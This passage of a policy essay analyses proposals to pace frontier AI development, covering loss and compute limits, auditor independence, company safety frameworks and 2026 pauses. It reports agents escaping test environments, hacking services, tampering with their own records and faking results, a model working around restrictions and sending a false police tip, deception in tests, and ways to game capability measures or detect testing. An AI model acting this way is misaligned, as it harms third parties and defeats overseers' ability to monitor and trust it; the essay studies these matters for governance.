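A subtler way to cheat would be to give tokens containing a Z a tiny probability instead. If these made up 1% of the test's tokens and the model gave each a probability of one in a trillion, they would add about 0.28 to its log-perplexity. A model whose true score was 0.65 would then score about 0.93, which is worse than GPT-4.

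An auditor who read the training code and data would probably catch this. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They are more worried about cases where honest people could disagree. For instance, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, because it believes this works better. This might worsen the model's score at predicting the next token, and an auditor would have to decide whether the company had changed its method to evade the rule.

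Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward cheating if a task is faulty. Anthropic has thousands of simulated environments in which its models practise tasks, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

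Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Kaplan that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse, but thinks Kaplan takes his own measurements of alignment too literally. Mowshowitz thinks training can make the scores look better while the model gets worse. That would strengthen Kaplan's conclusion but weaken his evidence for it.

Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit. Another of their worries is an "overhang", meaning progress that companies have made but not used. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit held. A company that broke the rule could then apply several years' worth of ideas in one training run, and a thief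 could do the same with stolen methods. This makes the rule more fragile, as the models of competition predict, because a defector could gain a decisive lead before its rivals found out.

Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect that people would notice flagrant cheating and could then improve the standard, and they would much prefer the proposal to also limit new pretraining methods. Kaplan doesn't reject it either, but he would add three measures to loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are reasonable, although each brings its own problems.

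### Limits on computing power and on test results

A limit on the computing power used to train a model looks easier to check, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. But Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability. Companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. If training methods became three times as efficient every year (an invented figure), after two years a company within a fixed limit could train a model that would have taken nine times as much computing power at the start. The model's perplexity would reflect most of that improvement.

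A limit on training also fails to cover what a model does afterwards. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws that assumed better AI would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length when used. OpenAI's flat scores from 2023 to 2025 support his warning for that period, though pretraining has since become important again.

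Some supporters of pacing would therefore limit all the computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, including what it spends on experiments. Such a limit would also slow the discovery of new methods, so it would leave a smaller overhang in ideas. But companies would have spare chips that they could switch back to capability research if the rule collapsed.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts would apply in much the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies could then not use the remaining computing power for safety research or to serve outside customers. They would rather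 count some harmless work by mistake than let capability research through, and they ignore anything that needs little computing power. An inspector could apply such a definition only by seeing what each large job on the company's chips was for. Electricity bills would not be enough, because they show how heavily the chips are used but not for what purpose.

Tests of the finished model come closest to what people are afraid of. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method behind Kaplan's index, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique that puts models and tests on one scale. In the simplest version of that theory, a model whose ability is *a* passes an item of difficulty *d* with probability

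1/(1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*)).

A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, which helps when companies use different ones. But the method works less well when the tests are too easy. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty passes half the time, and one more point of ability raises this to 73%. Going from five points above the difficulty to six raises the pass rate only from 99.3% to 99.8%, a change that a few faulty questions could hide.

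The best models are approaching this point on many tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Kaplan accepts that a company could game the capability index too, but thinks it would cost more. That is plausible for a product on sale, since customers can run their own tests and would go elsewhere if it did badly, but less plausible for a model the company keeps to itself. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range to be better at recognizing when they are being tested, so capability tests may become less reliable around where he expects the next jump in ability.

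The share of AI research that AI does matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it may be the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic tried to measure it by surveying its staff for its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, because the sample was too small, the questions were not precise enough, and earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it.

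One way around the problem is to write a rule that needs less measurement. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that companies should have to make a model public before using it for their own AI research. Anybody can see when a company releases a model, but checking whether its researchers had started using it earlier would still require looking inside the company. Mowshowitz also fears that the rule would create perverse incentives. One may be that a company in a hurry to use a model for research would have a new reason to release it before it was safe.

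### What inspectors see and who pays them

All of these measurements depend on people who work inside the company but do not answer to it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published after Amodei's September essay, describes what his proposed embedded evaluators would do. They would come from several organisations and have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and track certain measurements.

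Anthropic has published a first snapshot of three of these measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The last would help check compliance with a limit on capability research, because evaluators could compare the published breakdown with the company's internal records.

OpenAI's arrangements have been less definite. Altman said in September that it would admit embedded evaluators too, but The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays on limits names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post mentions both embedded evaluators and independent testers. OpenAI has been more open with data and was the first to publish its loss curve. Both companies have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Without an evaluator on site, the public has to take their word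 for how much they slowed it.

Payment from a company can compromise an inspector's independence. METR does not accept payment from companies for independent assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. It used roughly $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation. Free use is less of a temptation than a fee because METR cannot spend it on anything else. But an investigator that needs this much free use to do its work still depends on the company's goodwill.

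To protect auditors' independence, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships with companies, work on standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR's policy avoids that dependence but relies on donors, and it may be difficult to extend to permanent teams at every frontier developer.

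Limits on what inspectors may publish are a bigger problem at the moment. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. METR's investigators were able to say in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions they pointed out, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

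METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" so that confidential information would not help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this removal, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret it.

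Anthropic's reason is fair, since a report that showed rivals how to speed up their research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the question where the evidence is most open to interpretation. This would be less of a problem with a numerical limit, because an inspector would only need to report whether the company had kept to it.

But a shared rule should probably bar companies from censoring findings that they have broken the rule, because a general right to remove non-public information could easily cover such findings.

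### METR's access to OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in gives the most detailed picture so far of an outsider's access. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clarify how it had compiled the data and then to give them a fuller set of records, because they had pointed out gaps in their second draft. Wijk and colleagues say the extra data greatly strengthened their report. A fixed two-day visit would have produced a worse report, which supports Amodei's idea of keeping evaluators on site.

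OpenAI shared about 1,300 complete records of agents at work, including their private reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also knew that some of the attackers' activity was missing from the data. Parts of some records were false because the recorded agents had tampered with them. Inspectors of AI companies therefore need a way to confirm that records are genuine, even when the company is honest.

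OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred.

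Wijk and colleagues still concluded that OpenAI had removed nothing else important without letting them say so. They also acknowledged a conflict that no contract would entirely solve. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

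METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It now wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, with access to run the models and analyse the training data. The August investigation established what the agents did and a good deal about why, but investigators would need this deeper access to find out which part of the training made the agents willing to do it.

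All of this might still not catch a company that set out to deceive its inspectors. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. They put the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth was feasible when they wrote. So inspectors today can probably detect a careless breach of a shared rule, and perhaps one that many employees know about, but a small group determined to hide a training run might well succeed.

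### The dismissals at OpenAI

That makes employees who are willing to talk very important, but a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can speak. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

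Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, and an employee may share something in good faith that the company considers off limits. But the damage to inspection is much the same either way. Other employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less to evaluators.

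A written rule could help by stating what information staff may give evaluators without asking permission and protecting those who share it. Alaga and Schuett similarly propose protecting employees who report skipped tests. Embedded evaluators would depend less on favours from staff, but they would still need someone to tell them which of thousands of documents to read.

### Cotra's objection

Ajeya Cotra helped to investigate the break-in and welcomed OpenAI's perplexity scores, but she thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity two weeks after Amodei's plan appeared, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor can verify only a claim that is precise enough to be false. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague for that, and no company's public claims cover all the important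 questions. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to pass those tests.

She wants shared technical standards eventually, enforced uniformly, including internationally. But she thinks people first need to agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works. So she would have outside investigators behave more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

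Cotra gives practical reasons for publishing the details of safety work. Companies find it socially and legally hard to share these details privately with competitors, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy. Publishing would also let scientists outside the industry join in, and they gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can pick friendly evaluators.

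Supporters of limits have a partial answer to Cotra's objection, though they did not write it as a reply to her. An inspector can check whether a company has kept to a numerical limit or a waiting period without any theory of what makes AI dangerous. Larsen and colleagues hope that a crude standard like this would serve as a baseline that people could improve later. Cotra's objection has little force against such checks, but it has a lot of force against rules that let a company go further once its safeguards are "sufficient". Inspectors could tell when the company had to stop, but they would have no agreed way to judge when it could continue. The main proposals for capability thresholds all include a rule of this second kind.

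Brundage and colleagues think auditors can start by checking companies against their own policies, existing regulations and industry best practice, as long as the auditors can also choose their own criteria. These checks would catch broken promises but would not show whether the promises were adequate. They also doubt that openness can do as much as Cotra hopes, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Under their scheme, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full audit report, and the public would get a summary or an edited version.

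METR's October assessment of Anthropic came six weeks after Cotra's essay and shows how difficult her standard is to meet. To judge the risk, outsiders most need evidence about how fast AI is improving AI, but competitors would also most like to read that evidence. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. A regulator could see the full evidence and keep it confidential, but other developers would still have to take the regulator's word that a rival was keeping to the rule.

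## How developers have kept earlier commitments

Developers can also judge a rival by how well it kept its earlier promises. AI companies have made public safety commitments since 2023, and researchers have scored how well they kept some of them. Most of these commitments were vague and carried no penalty for breaking them, so the record is better evidence of how companies treat weak rules than of how they would treat strict ones.

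### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models' trained parameters, and publicly report what the models could and could not do.

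*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on these commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, the commitment to research on risks to society became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

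OpenAI came first with 83%, equivalent to 25 out of 30 questions. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, and each scored at least 60%. So the companies that a shared rule would mainly bind did better than the average.

The companies did worst at protecting trained parameters, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged a little over half. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues think this commitment was a poor fit for them. That reason doesn't apply to Meta, which also scored zero. Meta releases the parameters of many of its models, but the commitment was about unreleased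 ones.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences against theft. A company can also score well by publishing a good description of a practice that it follows loosely. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company that was already testing its models in 2023 got full marks for continuing.

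The wording also caused problems. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so they required almost nothing of a company slightly behind the frontier. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months.

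### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. This promise was much easier to check, because anybody can see whether a company has published a document.

All the leading American developers kept their promise in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework, though xAI was late. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen organisations with a published framework by October 2025, including twelve of the 20 signers of the Seoul commitments. Mistral, IBM and Zhipu are among the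 eight signers missing from the list.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies have published against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%.

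| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards against the risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: judging how large the risks are | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where most companies had not adopted practices they could borrow from older industries. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. These improvements are easy to make, and a shared rule could require them immediately.

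A rule could improve analysis less, because even the best practices combined score only 28%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most wrote about "severe" or "acceptable" risk without saying how to measure it. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. These low scores probably reflect the limits of current knowledge as well as a lack of effort.

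These percentages measure written promises. A company could raise its score with new promises that it then ignores, or lower it by deleting a promise it would have kept. Companies also mostly earn points for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and another team might have scored some of the wording differently. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't measure how safe it is relative to an airline, and it isn't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 53%, which measures conduct.

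The most worrying finding is that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. It is also unclear who has the final say. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its commitment. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account.

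### Clauses that depend on a rival

Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. The justification is marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If a rival's equally capable model will help anyone build a weapon, strict safeguards on the company's own model may do little to reduce the danger.

Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six companies compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The terms as of October 2025 were:

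| Company | When the idea entered its framework | What it allows or implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Narrowly in 2023, more broadly in October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then call for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if another developer lacks comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. |
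| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security. |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the harm could not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools and public research, which might include other models. |

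To use such a clause honestly, a company would have to establish that the rival's model had passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. It would know even less about a rival's model, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to resolve the doubt in favour of relaxing its safeguards.

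The reasoning also fits some risks better than others. It makes some sense for misuse, because an attacker can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. But a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice does more damage the more people use it, so a second careless company adds to the total harm. The same goes for agents that escape from test environments, since an escape at one company doesn't make an escape at another harmless.

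OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is a useful limit because two companies with this clause can't drive each other's safeguards down. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer that either of them took seriously.

Williams and colleagues also worry that commitments could erode gradually. If companies regard a 5% increase in risk as too small to matter and accept one ten times in a row, the total risk rises by 63%. Commitments could also weaken suddenly if one company's defection triggers several of these clauses at once, as in the fragile version of the rule in the invented example above, where a single defection returned the risk to its starting level.

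### How promises to pause changed

In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a line from its framework saying that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic, by contrast, made its policy more dependent on what rivals do. In 2023 it expected to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. By October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

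The larger change came in February 2026, with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy had committed the company to pause whenever its models' abilities exceeded its safeguards. Version 3 removed the promise to do so even if rivals carried on. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the most demanding measures into the second group. Anthropic argued that stopping while others continued would not make the world safer, which is also the main argument for a joint pause.

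The argument is reasonable, but the change still counts against relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic could withdraw the old commitment on its own and did so before the models became most dangerous. In its defence, Anthropic revised the commitment openly, which harms trust less than quietly breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat when companies don't explain what they changed.

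OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the announcement followed its model Astra coming close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Changing a rule just as a model nears its threshold looks suspicious, but the announced changes added duties, such as monitoring every training run in which a capable model uses tools.

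### OpenAI's summer slowdown

The events of 2026 are better evidence than the documents, because companies withheld something. Such restraint is a good sign for a shared rule if the company lost something by it, outsiders could confirm it, rivals did the same, and it lasted. Few of the cases meet all four conditions.

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then resumed the work in stages. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) added that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had hacked four services that OpenAI did not name. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

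OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but quantifies only the monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If running those models took 30% of the company's computing power (an invented figure), monitoring them would take another 6%. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

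Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for most of this. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cited commenters who asked what evidence the public could see. Some wondered whether labs would start using safety pauses to explain away disappointing training runs. OpenAI was under financial and competitive pressure at the time. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had overtaken it with revenue of more than $11.5 billion. This pressure made pausing a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, but it also gave the company more reason to want an excuse for poor results.

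By 11 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown was announced, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Altman had said that the slowdown would affect later releases more than the next one. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Altman was also talking to his staff about a voluntary pause that he hoped rival labs would join.

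Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, but two weeks later it had also paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models got out of their test environments. In response, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused training that was not essential, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic therefore slowed down within weeks of each other mainly because both had had accidents, rather than out of reciprocity.

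### The September pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of a test environment. While trying to search for information, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it within another three. In July more than two days had passed without anyone stepping in. The difference is some evidence that OpenAI had used the summer slowdown well.

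On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, along with evaluations and other runs that used tools. The pause came hours after the company disclosed a different problem, that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

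ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running, so the pause did not directly cut off revenue. But 北京商报 reports that OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened and to begin a new one with more alignment work. Abandoning a run wastes whatever the company has already spent on it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had warned earlier in the month that the shift towards safety would have a cost. He and Brockman later called the cost of the September pause real, but neither remark included an estimate of its size.

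OpenAI paused on its own initiative and did not make the pause depend on its rivals. That counts in its favour, and against the view that no company will ever slow down alone. But OpenAI decided by itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

Three days later OpenAI said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters said the release had been planned for October and cited reports of more deception in the tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

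Holding back a finished model is more convincing restraint than pausing training, because anyone can check whether a model is on sale. The company also gives up revenue it could have earned within weeks. OpenAI announced its decision a day before AI executives met Trump. The timing was convenient, but a company looking for good publicity would not normally choose to admit that its new model misbehaved.

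It is harder to confirm that the model failed for the stated reason, or that OpenAI fixed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A safety standard should hold a model back only until it passes, so a delay of a month or two isn't a failure in itself. To know whether OpenAI upheld the standard, an outsider would need to see both models' results on the same tests and know that OpenAI had not trained the second model specifically to do well on them.

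OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards at each stage from research to release, and the company says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Its main competitor, Anthropic, did not wait for it and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This is a good example of the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI complains about, though Anthropic broke no commitment, since nothing obliged it to hold back.

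### Anthropic's internet suspension

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, October 2026).

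In one of the cases, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". The delay suggests that monitoring was at least as much of a problem as access.

The suspension probably cost Anthropic little money, since it could still train and release models, and customers' agents could still use the internet. It mainly hampered research, because a test on a copy of the internet may reveal less about how an agent behaves on the real one. A model that detects the difference may also detect that it is being tested.

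An inspector with access to network records could check such a suspension fairly easily. OpenAI had tightened its network controls in August, so the two companies now had roughly similar precautions without an agreement. Such precautions would make a good first item for a common standard because they place little burden on developers, who all run the same risk. Complying with them would provide little evidence of whether companies could keep a more burdensome rule.

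### Conduct since the White House accord

The accord of 29 September is the closest thing to a shared rule that the leading American developers have signed. Nearly ten weeks later, it is still hard to say whether any signer has broken it. The signers promised internal controls and outside audits but set no standard for them, so almost any serious effort would count as compliance.

Anthropic's internet suspension and OpenAI's November account of its safeguards both fit the accord's first layer, which covers monitoring and preventing unintended hacking. But both companies had started this work before they signed, and would probably have continued it anyway. Wang and colleagues also had difficulty separating the effect of the 2023 commitments from what companies would have done without them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, ten days after the signing, probably didn't help the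 outside evaluators the accord relies on. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in November, which the accord allows because it doesn't limit the speed of development.

The signers could still avoid the main weakness of the 2023 commitments by publishing what they have done. If they reported after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the first reports would come at the end of March 2027. A promise with a specific time frame, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, would be easier to report on.

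### The withheld cryptographic findings

The most recent example is the only clear case of joint restraint. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, and they had told the US government before the announcement. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

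Both companies gave up some prestige, which matters in an industry that advertises its models with mathematical discoveries. But publishing was less tempting than training a better model. Publishing an attack on widely used cryptography could have harmed the companies' own customers and would have angered the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

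Outsiders have better evidence for this claim than for most of the year's others. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). A trusted body can evidently confirm a secret finding without revealing it. The same approach might work for the evidence about AI research that Anthropic removed from METR's report. It is harder to verify that nobody at either company will misuse the methods or let them leak.

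The restraint is also fragile, because an agreement between the two companies can't stop anyone else from finding the same weaknesses. If two labs found them separately, a third may too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Withholding the discoveries therefore mainly gives others time to replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and much of the internet will probably take longer.

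### How the cases compare

Most of the restraint in 2026 came after a company found problems in its own systems. In the simple model of competition, the company's own expected loss from continuing had risen above what it could gain, so it had a selfish reason to stop. None of these cases tested the harder question of whether a company would follow a rule requiring it to stop when it thought its safeguards were good enough, or when most of the danger fell on other people.

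| Case | Was it costly? | Could outsiders verify it? | Did rivals do the same? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer slowdown | Yes, by its own account | Hardly | Anthropic paused some training, after its own incidents | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, including an abandoned training run | Hardly | It did not depend on them | Until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
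| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, in delayed sales | The delay, but not the reason | Anthropic released new models in November | Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic's internet suspension | A little | Only with access to its records | OpenAI had already tightened its controls | Too early to tell |
| White House accord | Little so far | Barely, without a standard | All six companies signed | Too early to tell |
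| Cryptographic findings | A little | Partly, through governments | Yes, jointly | Only until someone else finds them |

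## What competition law forbids and what law could enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided independently to pause training in 2026, as any company may. If they had agreed to pause together, they might have broken competition law (called antitrust law in the US). This law forbids rivals from making deals at their customers' expense, and good intentions are not a general defence.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

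The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under it. States and customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times their loss.

A plaintiff first has to prove that an agreement existed. In most cases the court then applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But some agreements are illegal per se, and courts condemn them without hearing any justification. These include price fixing, the best-known example, and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce, develop or sell.

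As Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se because they are so likely to harm competition. If a court treated a pause this way, the developers would lose before they could present any evidence of the danger.

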